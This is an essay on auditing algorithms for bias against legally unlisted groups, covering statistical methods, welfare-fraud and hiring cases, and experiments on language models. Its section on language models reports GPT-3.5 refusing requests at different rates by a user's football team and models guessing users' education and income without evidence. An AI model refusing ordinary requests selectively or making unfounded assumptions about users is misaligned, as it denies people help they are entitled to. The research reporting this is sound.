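Comparing errors instead of selection rates does not help. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that anyone could accuse an imperfect model of being unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, similarly conclude that protecting every group would essentially require perfect predicted probabilities. For example, if a lender's average prediction must be accurate for every group, there can be no borrowers whose predicted risk of default is too high, because the average prediction for those borrowers would also be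 too high.

Allowing only groups defined by applicants' features excludes very little, and may not exclude *R*, if any set of feature combinations can define a group. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million possible combinations, so 1,000 applicants might each have a different one. The auditor could then define *R* by listing the combinations that belong to rejected applicants.

The auditor therefore has to choose a limited class of groups before looking at the decisions, such as every group defined by at most three features. All the methods below need such a class, but which features and groups should be included depends on more than statistics.

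### Auditing many subgroups

Kearns and colleagues were concerned about tools that seem fair to large groups but are unfair to combinations of them. Suppose half the applicants are Black and half are white, with equal numbers of men and women of each race. A tool that accepts only the Black men and the white women accepts 50% of each race and 50% of each sex, but no Black women and no white men. Kearns and colleagues called this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

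Their definition of subgroup fairness covers every group *g* in a chosen class *G*. For selection rates, it requires

share of applicants in *g* × | overall selection rate − selection rate of *g* | ≤ *γ*

where *γ* is the largest disparity the auditor will tolerate. A second version compares false positive rates, meaning how often a tool predicts something, such as a default, for people to whom it does not happen. The definition covers groups formed from protected attributes, but the formula works equally well for game purchases or browsers.

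Gamers made up 20% of the applicants in the earlier hiring example. The tool selected 22% of them and 39% of applicants overall, so their disparity is

0.20 × | 0.39 − 0.22 | = 0.034

In the example about single parents, they made up 6.25% of applicants. The tool selected 20% of them and 38.75% of applicants overall:

0.0625 × | 0.3875 − 0.20 | ≈ 0.012

If *γ* is 0.02, the tool that disadvantaged gamers fails the audit and the tool that disadvantaged single parents passes, although each roughly halved its group's chances. Multiplying by group size prevents a few unlucky people from dominating the audit, but it also allows a tool to treat a small group very badly and still pass.

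The number of groups makes this search difficult. Kearns and colleagues showed that finding an unfairly treated group is essentially the same problem as learning to predict the tool's decisions. If an auditor can train a simple model that predicts who gets rejected better than a trivial guess, then either the people it picks out or everyone else will show a disparity. Under the usual assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can do this for every dataset, even for simple classes of groups. In practice, ordinary machine learning often works. The team used it to audit and train models on a dataset about crime in different communities, with 18 protected attributes. They looked at groups for which a weighted sum of these attributes exceeds a cutoff, which can be hard to describe in words.

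Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, search instead for groups that have a simple description, such as women with a disability. They propose a measure that compares how common each group is in two sets of people. If an auditor uses it to compare the applicants a tool selected with those it rejected, it is

maximum subgroup discrepancy = largest value of | group's share of the selected − group's share of the rejected |

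This is the largest demographic disparity of any group in the class, ignoring the sign. Gamers were 11.3% of the selected and 25.6% of the rejected, a difference of 14.3 percentage points. For any one tool, this difference always equals the disparity of Kearns and colleagues divided by the same number:

0.034 ÷ (0.39 × 0.61) ≈ 0.143

The overall share of applicants selected is 0.39, and the share rejected is 0.61. The two measures therefore rank groups in the same order, and both give more weight to large groups.

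The main advance is in the search, which Němeček and colleagues turn into an optimisation problem that existing software can solve without checking every group separately. They tested the method on ten sets of US census data with up to 14 protected attributes and more than five billion possible groups. It almost always found the group with the largest discrepancy within ten minutes. These tests compared groups of people, such as those earning more or less than $50,000, and did not examine an AI tool's decisions.

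The amount of data needed for reliable results grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but the formal guarantee is still weak for small samples. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, 1,000 selected applicants and 1,000 rejected ones, the formula gives a margin of 60 percentage points at 95% confidence, meaning the true discrepancy could exceed the measured one by that much. With 100,000 applicants in each group, the margin is 6 points. These margins are worst cases, and the estimates in the census tests stabilized much faster.

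*humancompatible.detect* (2025) offers this search as standalone software and can also test whether the disparity for one named group exceeds a given tolerance. *CIFA* (2026) applies a subgroup search to face-analysis software. It combines race, gender and age with the visual conditions of the picture, so some of the groups it searches are defined partly by conditions that no discrimination law lists.

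### Accurate predictions within groups

Lenders often use a predicted probability rather than a simple yes or no. Predictions are calibrated if they match what happens on average, so that about 6% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 6% default. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires this for every group in a chosen class. For each group *S* and each prediction *v*, it requires

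| *v* − average true probability among members of *S* with prediction *v* | ≤ *α*

where *α* is the permitted error. The formal definition also allows exceptions for a share *α* of each group. Nobody can observe true probabilities, so an auditor estimates them from how often the outcome occurs.

Ordinary calibration is not enough, as the earlier example of the lender that priced loans by gaming alone shows. Its 6% prediction for gamers was right on average, but the true rate was 4% for those with higher incomes and 8% for those with low incomes. If *α* is 1 percentage point and the class includes both groups, the lender's predictions fail because they are off by 2 points for each group.

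To train a multicalibrated model, an algorithm looks for a group and a prediction level where the average is too far off. It corrects those predictions and repeats the search until it finds no more violations. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this need not make a model much less accurate, since its average squared error can be kept less than 6*α* above that of the best model in any chosen set. This makes sense because correcting a wrong average usually improves predictions.

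Later work has reduced the data required. The original algorithm needed a number of records that grows as 1/*ε*⁷, where *ε* is the average calibration error in the worst-off group. By this bound, halving the error takes 128 times as many records. Algorithms from 2022 reduced the growth to 1/*ε*⁴, and one from 2025 made 1/*ε*³ possible, so that halving the error takes 8 times as many. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general, apart from slowly growing factors. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/*ε*² records, and so does multicalibration if the number of groups stays fixed as the error shrinks.

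Accurate predictions do not ensure similar selection rates, as in the earlier example of the lender that refused everyone with a low income. Multicalibration also cannot correct unfair data. If supervisors have always rated gamers lower than they deserve, a model that accurately predicts those ratings will underrate gamers too.

Methods based on combinations of features also work poorly with features such as age or hours spent playing games, which have no natural dividing line. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a test that psychologists use to check whether exam questions are equally hard for different groups. An auditor could use the adapted test to check whether a lender's model makes larger errors for people who play more games.

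1. The auditor sorts borrowers by hours of play.
2. For each borrower, the auditor subtracts the actual outcome from the prediction, and then subtracts the average of these errors.
3. The auditor adds up the results one borrower at a time.

If hours of play make no difference, the running total should stay fairly close to zero. The test statistic is

*S* = largest absolute running total ÷ (*σ* × √*n*)

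where *σ* is the standard deviation of the errors and *n* is the number of borrowers. A value above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level. The point where the total is furthest from zero becomes the dividing line, and the method then tests the people on each side in the same way. The auditor does not have to decide in advance how much someone must play to count as a gamer.

Debelak also distinguishes errors that all go in one direction from inconsistent ones. An essay-marking system might give all non-native speakers marks that are too low, or it might mark some of them correctly and others arbitrarily. An average could hide the second problem. The method's false alarm rate was satisfactory in simulations. Like multicalibration, it requires data on actual outcomes, which lenders lack for people they refused loans.

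### Billions of groups and millions of false alarms

A class of simple groups can still be enormous. If an auditor has 20 yes-or-no features, each definition can require a "yes", require a "no", or ignore the feature. As Němeček and colleagues note, this gives three options for each feature:

3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 groups

One of these has no conditions and contains everyone, which leaves about 3.5 billion. If the tool treated all the groups alike, testing each of them at the 5% level would produce on average

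3,486,784,400 × 0.05 ≈ 174 million false alarms

Many of the groups overlap, so false alarms would tend to occur together, but this does not change their average number. The calculation assumes that each group has enough members to test. With 1,000 applicants, the average group would contain only about 0.3 people, and most would be empty.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms to at most 5%, but a disparity has to be larger to count as significant.

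| Groups in the class | Number | Average false alarms at the 5% level | Gap needed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named group | 1 | 0.05 | 2.0 standard errors |
| One feature | 40 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Up to two features | 800 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Up to three features | 9,920 | 496 | 4.6 |
| Any number of features | 3.5 billion | 174 million | 6.8 |

The gap between gamers and other applicants in the hiring example is 5.5 standard errors. An auditor who tests every group with up to three features would still find it significant, but one who tests all 3.5 billion groups would not. Adding complicated groups to an audit can therefore hide a disparity in a simple group.

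The Bonferroni correction is strict because it guards against even a single false alarm. Auditors who want a list of groups to investigate may accept a few mistakes and limit the expected share of flags that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor calculates for each of *m* groups the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large, and sorts these probabilities from lowest to highest. To limit false flags to 10%, the auditor finds the last position *k* at which

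probability at position *k* ≤ (*k* ÷ *m*) × 0.10

and flags every group up to that position. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, applied a 10% limit to COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to predict reoffending. They tested 58 groups by race, sex and age, using records of 6,781 people.

They flagged a group only if its false positive rate appeared to be more than 5 percentage points above the average. A tolerance like this keeps an auditor with a lot of data from flagging trivial gaps, such as the 2-point gap for the second Dutch cluster. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) develops other tests that limit the share of false flags. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines such tests with a tolerance and tries them on simulated data with 1,000 people in 26 groups, about 38 per group. The guarantees in this line of work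 are generally approximations that are accurate only in large samples, so they are least reliable for small groups.

### Testing on data the search has not used

Corrections for multiple tests need a known number of tests, but a clustering algorithm builds clusters to fit the data instead of choosing from a fixed list. Some clusters will therefore look unusual even if the audited system treats everyone alike. Holstege and colleagues showed this with 1,000 simulated datasets in which the average outcome was the same for every group. They found substantial differences between clusters when they measured them on the data that had produced them, but the differences disappeared on data they had set aside.

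An auditor who tests groups on held-out data has to correct only for the groups tested, no matter how many the search considered. Suppose the auditor in the hiring example searches half the applicants, chooses the ten worst-off groups and tests them on the other half. With ten tests, a gap has to exceed 2.8 standard errors to be statistically significant. The gap for gamers would be about 3.9 standard errors with half the data, well above that threshold.

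Held-out data protect against false alarms, but the audit will still miss gamers if they are not among those ten groups. In the search half, their gap would again be about 3.9 standard errors. Among 9,920 groups, chance would produce about one other gap that large. Among billions of groups, it could produce a great many, and gamers might not make the list. The list could also fill up with variations on the same group, such as gamers without children or gamers who rent.

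Even with held-out data, an auditor who tests several clusters needs to correct for multiple testing. In the simulations, false alarms occurred much more than 5% of the time without the correction. The correction brought the rate down to 5% or less but made real differences harder to detect.

There is also some disagreement about what counts as a false alarm. Holstege and colleagues trained models to predict outcomes unrelated to people's features. The predictions still differed between clusters because the models had picked up patterns in random noise, and these differences were significant under an ordinary test. The researchers suggest an alternative test that shuffles the outcomes many times to see how large a gap noise alone can produce, but they leave the choice to the auditor. The ordinary test seems more appropriate for an audit of outcomes, because gamers who are refused loans still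 go without them, even if the refusals happen because the lender's model has learned noise.

### Minimum sizes and simple definitions

Very small groups often have extreme outcomes by chance. If a tool selects 39% of applicants at random, the probability that it selects nobody from a group of ten is

0.61¹⁰ ≈ 0.7%

In a thousand such groups, about seven would have a selection rate of zero. Němeček and colleagues required at least ten people in a group, while the Dutch audit required thousands. Cherian and Candès found that small groups can also make the results for large ones less useful, because a single margin of error that is valid for every group has to be wide enough for the smallest, which makes it too wide for the rest. They adjust the margin to the size of the group instead.

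A minimum cluster size can exclude the people an audit should protect, and it does not exclude *R*, the set of all rejected applicants, which has 610 members in the hiring example. Testing on held-out data excludes *R* if the auditor defines it by a list of names, because none of those people are in the new data. But if the auditor defines *R* as everyone who scores below the tool's threshold, the definition also applies to new applicants, and those below the threshold would again have a selection rate of 0%.

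Limiting the complexity of definitions usually excludes this version of *R* too, because a modern model's scoring formula is far too long to count as simple. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require that a simple calculation can determine who belongs to a group, such as checking four features or following a short decision tree. A random set of people would fail this test because it can only be described by listing its members. If the tool itself follows a simple rule, as DUO's did, the class may still include groups that the tool always rejects. The disparity is then real, and the agency has to justify its rule.

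A computer may easily identify a group that is impossible to describe in words. For example, a cluster could consist of everyone whose scrolling and clicking is closest to a certain average pattern. An auditor with the right data could store that pattern, assign new applicants to the cluster and test whether the tool rejects its members more often than other applicants. A search limited to three yes-or-no features would probably miss the cluster, because its members share no simple combination of features.

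## What audits have found about unlisted groups

An auditor who suspects that a system penalises a particular trait, such as having money problems, can test that trait directly instead of searching for clusters. The best evidence from such tests concerns the models that welfare agencies use to score people for fraud checks, because journalists and campaigners have obtained some of them. There are also experiments on language models, which anyone can query. There is much less evidence on hiring and prices.

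### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model turned 315 pieces of information about each person into a risk score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, but investigators went into the homes of others, reportedly going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

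The city eventually gave the model to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. It also accidentally disclosed the training data in the code of a web page. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues tested the model on these data. They treated the top 10% of scores as high-risk and ran two tests on each characteristic.

1. They compared real people who had the characteristic with people who did not. If the model rates more than 10% of parents as high-risk, parents are over-represented.
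2. They made copies of the data, turned everyone into a parent in one and a non-parent in another, and scored both. Nothing else differed between the copies, so any gap came from parenthood itself.

In the first test, parents were over-represented by a factor of almost 1.7, so the model rated about 17% of them as high-risk. In the second, having one child led to a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other traits that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. Removing the number of children from the model would probably have left most of the gap in place.

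People with money problems were also over-represented by a factor of 1.7, and were more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as people without them. This figure comes from the first test, so it includes the effect of everything that tends to go with money problems. The model also gave higher scores to people with roommates or drug problems. The Dutch equal treatment act lists none of these characteristics.

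Age changed the score more than anything else. Setting everyone's age to young instead of old raised the average from 0.45 to 0.559, although the training data contained only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample. The EU directive that protects young people from age discrimination covers only employment.

The model also disadvantaged people on protected grounds. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be rated high-risk, and people who struggled with Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as fluent speakers. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination by origin.

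Lighthouse Reports and WIRED reported that the model classed single mothers as especially high-risk. That was true of some single mothers, but the model's variable for being single barely affected the score. The riskiest profile in this part of the analysis was a woman with children whose current or latest relationship had lasted two years and who had had money problems for 500 days. Women with this profile were almost three times as likely to be classed as high-risk as men with the opposite characteristics. This comparison does not measure a penalty for single parenthood, because the two groups also differ in sex and the other characteristics in the profile.

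Rotterdam's code included a check for whether the high-risk group contained too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had not used the check, which in any case did not cover parents or people with money problems.

Braun and colleagues could not find out who in the data had actually broken the rules, so they cannot say whether parents deserved their higher scores. The training data were also unrepresentative. About half the people in them had committed some infraction, compared with 21% of recipients whom the city investigated at random. But the model was not accurate enough to make a high score harmless. By the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better than picking people at random, which suggests that the share of investigations that found something was about

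1.5 × 21% ≈ 32%

By this rough estimate, two out of three people the model selected had done nothing wrong. Parents and people with money problems faced more than their share of needless investigations, unless the model was much more accurate for them than for everyone else.

The city suspended the model in 2021, after changing its variables four times, and told the journalists that it was designing a replacement. It accepted their overall findings and had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. The results apply to the version used in 2020 and 2021, because the city retrained the model every year.

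### The French family-benefits score

France's national family benefits fund, CNAF, also uses a score to choose which households to check. In October 2024, fifteen organisations led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. They object that it makes people with low incomes and single parents, among others, targets of suspicion.

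La Quadrature du Net argues, in part, that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination. This is ambitious, since some single parents are men, and indirect discrimination would be easier to claim. French law would allow a more obvious argument because it lists family situation and economic vulnerability as grounds of discrimination, so single parents and poor people are not strictly unlisted groups in France. But the claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice for a ruling that would apply across Europe, and EU directives list sex but not family situation or economic vulnerability.

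The evidence about the score's effects is less detailed than in Rotterdam. CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias, but then carried out an internal study in 2025, which the claimants obtained. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the study found that the algorithm has discriminatory effects. This is one party's description of the study, and it does not show how much single parenthood or a low income raised anyone's score.

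CNAF replaced the 2018 version of its model in January 2026, and the internal study covered both the old and new versions, according to a brief by La Quadrature du Net (2026). CNAF published the new model's source code on 15 January and presents the model as more transparent. With the code, outsiders could repeat Rotterdam's second test by scoring the same household once with one parent and once with two. To estimate how many single parents the model selects, they would also need realistic household data.

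In notes published by CNAF (2025), a working group on ethics acknowledged a high risk of litigation over such models across Europe and expected that CNAF could hardly avoid a debate about choosing households at random. Random checks would give a single parent the same chance of a visit as anyone else. They would also let CNAF see whether single parents really make more errors, which is the information missing in Rotterdam.

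The written phase of the court case was due to end in January 2026. In a statement published by the trade union federation Solidaires (2026), the claimants said they expected a public hearing that spring. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from a welfare fraud model before relying on it. In a 2025 analysis, Lighthouse Reports found that an early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers reduced the gap by changing how much weight different people had in the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city dropped the model after the pilot.

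Those groups are defined by nationality and sex, so the project shows a burden moving between protected groups. The burden could also move to an unlisted group. Suppose a city investigates 1,000 people a year, including 400 migrants, and adjusts its model so that only 300 are migrants. If it still investigates 1,000 people, it will add the 100 non-migrants with the next-highest scores. These might mostly be people with money problems, which an audit by nationality and sex would not reveal.

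### Refusals and tone in language models

An early result about language models comes from *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), in which Li, Chen and Saphra gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of invented users, followed by requests that it might refuse. Its refusal rate depended partly on which American football team the user supported. The researchers suggest that the model inferred the user's politics from the team. Football fans, like gamers, are clearly an unlisted group, but GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

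In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 for career advice. They asked each model 30 questions, eight times each, changing only a sentence in which the user claimed to be younger or older, male or female, and US-born or an immigrant. They found no refusals. This does not contradict the football result, because the questions were harmless and gave the models no reason to refuse.

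The answers differed slightly in tone. GPT-4 used more cautious words such as "might" and "perhaps" with younger men than with older US-born women, but the difference was only about one extra word for every two or three answers. Even this may be chance. The team compared all 28 pairs of identities on four measures for two models:

28 × 4 × 2 = 224 tests

Chance alone would make about 11 of the 224 tests significant at the 5% level. The smallest p-value among the large gaps that Amiri-Margavi and colleagues report is 0.012, far too high to survive a Bonferroni correction. They did not correct for multiple tests and present their results as hypotheses for others to check.

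The study also provides little evidence about unlisted groups, since most employment laws list sex and national origin. Youth comes closest to an exception, because US federal law protects only workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination. A similar experiment could have users mention that they play video games or are raising a child alone.

### What models infer from neutral questions

Users often do not describe themselves, but a model may still make assumptions about them. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, tested this with 212 questions that contain no information about the person asking, such as how to improve a credit score or what to know before going on a cruise. They told 18 models to infer the author's gender, race, education, socioeconomic status, and whether the author lived in a city or the countryside. For each trait, they calculated

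response rate = questions for which the model gave a specific answer ÷ all questions

The right answer was always that there was no way to tell, so the models should never have guessed. Grok-4, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed nearly 100% of the time, while GPT-5 almost always declined to.

Most models were more likely to guess the three traits that discrimination laws usually leave out. For example, Qwen2.5-72B guessed the author's education for more than 95% of the questions but seldom guessed gender or race. Developers may have trained models to be careful about the traits that audits usually cover. The study did not test this explanation, and education may also be easier to guess from the style of a question.

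The models usually assumed that the author was well educated, well off and living in a city, and rarely assumed the opposite. A model that assumes this about everyone makes the same guess for any two people who ask the same question, so it is not sorting them into groups, but its answer can suit some of them badly. For example, advice on saving for retirement that assumes a high income may be useless to someone on a low one.

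It is less clear whether the guesses change the advice. Panda and colleagues report detailed results only for gender. They compared each model's ordinary answer with the answers it gave when told the user's gender, and found that the ordinary answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed that the user was male, the average distance was 0.93 to the male version and 0.96 to the female version. The differences were consistent but small, and they do not show that anyone received worse advice. Instructing the models not to guess without evidence eliminated most of the guesses, although some models still assumed that users were well educated.

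### Role-played decisions and what people think deserves an audit

People now also let AI agents make everyday choices for them, such as how to book an appointment. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for bias in such choices. They used a US survey of how people spend their time to generate scenarios from 17 areas of life, each with two reasonable options. GPT-5.4 then played 20 different characters from each group, and the team measured

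disparity = highest share of any group choosing an option − lowest share of any group choosing it

The groups were defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. Political ideology is the closest of these to an unlisted trait. The main US federal employment statutes do not list it, but some other laws, including Dutch law, cover political opinion.

The team collected 506 scenarios with a significant disparity. In one, 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character in the other four political groups did. In another, none of the very conservative characters used a building's digital reminder system, while all of the liberal ones did. Non-binary characters tended to choose the more private option, and Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking portal, less often than white, Black and Asian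 characters.

The figure of 506 does not measure how common such disparities are, because the researchers were looking for them. When a scenario produced no disparity, they could have the model write another, up to three times. They also did not correct for multiple tests, so some of the 506 are probably due to chance. Two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, ranked the groups in the same order in more than 92% of the 306 scenarios that the team repeated, so most of the disparities are not due to chance.

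The researchers then asked 500 US adults which of these 306 cases most deserved a review for bias. Each participant saw two cases at a time and picked one, and together they made 8,010 choices. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turned the choices into a priority score *θ* for each case:

probability that people pick case *i* over case *j* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*θⱼ* − *θᵢ*))

Two cases with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. When several people saw the same pair, two of them picked the same case only 52.9% of the time. Their combined choices still put 36 cases clearly above average and 34 clearly below, for a total of 70, compared with about 17 if they had chosen at random.

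These priorities mostly did not follow the size of the disparity.

| Trait | Correlation between disparity and priority |
|---|---|
| Political ideology | 0.26 |
| Gender identity | 0.06 |
| Race | 0.04 |

Even for political ideology, size accounts for only about 7% of the variation in priority (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Participants gave more weight to high-stakes cases and to cases where every character in a group made the same choice. The highest-ranked case was about socialising before a job interview, and the lowest-ranked was about reading to a child for longer at bedtime.

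The written explanations suggest why the size of a disparity mattered only for politics. Participants often thought that race should play no part in a decision, which makes even a small racial difference objectionable. They mentioned stereotyping or racism in 21% of explanations about race, compared with 5% of those about politics. They could imagine reasons conservatives and liberals might choose differently, so they were more likely to object when the difference looked exaggerated. This reasoning resembles the legal criterion of relevance, and it suggests that disparities for unlisted groups may have to be larger before people worry about them.

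Public opinion is a poor guide on its own, however, because participants sometimes accepted a disparity when it matched their stereotypes. One participant thought it realistic for men to be less involved with their children. In another case, all the non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones. That disparity is about as extreme as possible, but the case ranked 276th out of 306. The participants were all recruited online, and more of them were liberal than conservative.

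Alexander and colleagues point out that small assumptions could add up if a personal agent applied them to a real user. For example, an agent that keeps choosing phone calls over online forms leaves the user with fewer records for a later complaint. But their characters were invented, and a model told to play a conservative may behave differently from a model acting for a conservative user.

### Hiring tools that pass in aggregate

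The pymetrics records used to study repeated rejection also show that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit and still put a group at a disadvantage. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratios separately for each position. After correcting for multiple tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants at 5.3%. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at those positions as often as they recommended the most selected group, about 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

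A small invented example shows how pooling positions hides this.

| Position | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| B | 64 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Both | 104 of 200 | 112 of 200 | 0.93 |

New York's guidance on its hiring audits appears to let vendors pool data from several employers. The researchers recommend that auditors measure each position separately, because the higher rate at position B doesn't help someone who applied for position A. Pooling could also hide unequal outcomes for unlisted groups. For example, if a vendor's tools scored gamers higher for drone pilot jobs and lower for office jobs, the overall ratio for gamers might look acceptable.

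The disparities concern race, a protected ground. They are probably underestimates, since about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the analysis. The games contain no obvious information about race. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased.

The same records could support an audit of unlisted groups, because they include how each applicant played the games. An auditor could check, for example, whether slow or cautious players fare badly across many employers. Some difference would be unsurprising, because the models select people by how they play. The auditor would also need to know whether slow players are worse at the jobs, but the researchers had no independent data on applicants' suitability.

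### Different prices for the same groceries

Personalised prices are hard to audit because customers rarely see what others pay. To compare prices on the grocery delivery service Instacart in 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers in four cities look up the same products from the same stores at the same time. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and some shoppers saw prices as much as 23% higher than others did. Instacart replied that it was testing prices at random and did not use personal data to set them. It ended the price tests in December 2025.

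Some volunteers saw higher Instacart prices than others, but the test did not link the prices to any trait. If Instacart assigned prices at random, no group was worse off on average. To find out whether it did, an auditor would need to record traits such as using a default browser or living alone, and check whether the same people keep seeing the higher prices.

The Dutch car insurers' surcharge for people whose house number includes a letter is still a clearer case, because these people actually paid more and anyone can check who shares the trait.

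### Harm to a group or only a difference

A result shows harm to an unlisted group if real people in that group get worse outcomes than others, whether or not the treatment is justified.

| System | Unlisted trait tested | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam's fraud model | Parenthood, money problems | Harm: more exposure to investigations |
| French benefits score | Single parenthood, low income | Alleged harm of unknown size |
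| Amsterdam's fraud model | None | Errors moving between protected groups |
| GPT-3.5's refusals | Football team | A difference in output for invented users |
| Career advice | Being young, at most | A small difference in tone, possibly chance |
| Neutral questions | Education, income, location | Unsupported guesses, with little evidence of their effects |
| Everyday decisions | Political ideology | A difference between role-played characters |
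| pymetrics hiring tools | None | Harm to protected groups |
| Instacart's prices | None | Different prices, with no link to a group |
| Dutch car insurance | House number with a letter | Harm: a higher price |

The Dutch student-grant check also counts as a harmful case, because it marked vocational students living near their parents as high-risk far more often than other students. None of the language-model results counts as one, because the experiments could detect differences in a model's output but did not follow real users to see whether those differences led to a worse job, a higher price or a missed benefit.

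## Which clusters should be audited

No law required anyone to check how Rotterdam's fraud model treated parents or people with money problems. Journalists found disparities for both groups only because they obtained the model. Few unlisted groups will get that kind of scrutiny from journalists, so it matters how auditors choose which groups to examine.

Many audits stick to groups that discrimination law lists. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), a set of criteria for auditors, takes its racial categories from US employment guidelines, requires auditors to include at least men and women, and adds every combination of race and gender. There is a good case for this, because a list in a statute has more authority than an auditor's hunch and companies know in advance what they will have to calculate. Auditors who choose the groups themselves could also leave out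 those with awkward results.

### The argument for auditing without protection

The argument against limiting audits to listed groups has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An audit gathers information and does not make anyone liable.
2. A group gets legal protection only if there is evidence that its members are disadvantaged.
3. For clusters without a name, only an audit can supply that evidence.
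4. The legal criteria for protection should therefore not decide which clusters auditors examine.

Using those criteria to choose which clusters to audit would be circular, because they require evidence of disadvantage that only an audit would produce.

### Whether an audit only gathers information

New York's hiring law fits the first premise because it doesn't require employers to act on the results. But audit results can soon lead to legal standards. The four-fifths rule began as a rule of thumb in federal guidelines, and people now compare New York's published ratios with it. If auditors routinely published a ratio for gamers, employers could reasonably expect pressure for a law requiring them to keep it above 0.8.

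Audit results are less likely to support a discrimination claim for unlisted groups than for listed ones. A ratio of 0.51 for women can support a lawsuit, while the same ratio for gamers cannot unless a legislature or court extends protection to them. The exception is a cluster that turns out to be a proxy for sex or ethnicity. An employer who avoids the audit for fear of finding such a proxy is avoiding evidence about people the law already protects.

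Standards can also weaken. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the state replaced the law before it took effect and dropped that duty.

An audit can change someone's moral responsibility even when it does not change their legal liability. Some philosophers trace the wrong of indirect discrimination to indifference or negligence. At a 2023 conference of CEPDISC, a centre for discrimination research at Aarhus University, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre objected that this leaves out people who could not have known the effects of what they did. A lender whose model groups applicants by how they scroll may be unable to know the model's effects before an audit, but not afterwards. The first premise is therefore true only of legal liability. The added moral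 responsibility is hardly a reason to avoid audits.

### Whether protection has to wait for evidence

The philosopher Jannik Zeiser imagines a data scientist called Conrad who is well qualified for a job. A model rejects him because he was born on a Tuesday, and people born on a Tuesday are less likely to do well in the job. Zeiser thinks that anyone who calls this discrimination faces a dilemma.

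- If the cluster is stable, its members may keep losing out and become disadvantaged in a familiar way. But this takes time, and nobody can tell in advance which clusters it will happen to.
- If the cluster is unstable, Conrad's complaint has to be about something else, such as an arbitrary criterion or a secret one. These may wrong him, but not as a member of a group.

Zeiser applies the second point to Wachter's theory of artificial immutability. If people cannot change a characteristic only because they do not know about it, the problem is secrecy. Whether the characteristic itself is immutable is a separate question. Being born on a Tuesday, for example, is clearly immutable.

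In later work, Zeiser accepts the word "discrimination" when an algorithm systematically disadvantages a group, but finds no evidence that this has happened to any algorithmic group. Zeiser would therefore not protect such groups yet, and would instead stop algorithms from placing disproportionate burdens on particular individuals.

Zeiser seems right that there is little evidence of unlisted groups that are disadvantaged across several areas of life. The pymetrics study found that models repeatedly rejected some people, but not that those people had anything in common. Rotterdam's parents and the Dutch vocational students were each worse off under only one system. But hardly anyone has looked for such groups, so the lack of evidence is a weak reason to think they do not exist.

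Limiting burdens on individuals would also require audits. A vendor that supplies ten employers could count how many of them rejected each applicant. This count would reveal an applicant whom all ten rejected for a reason that nobody else shares, and whom a search for clusters would miss. But if only one employer penalized people born on a Tuesday, each of those people would have just one extra rejection, and the count would not reveal the penalty. An auditor therefore needs both the count for each applicant and the search for clusters.

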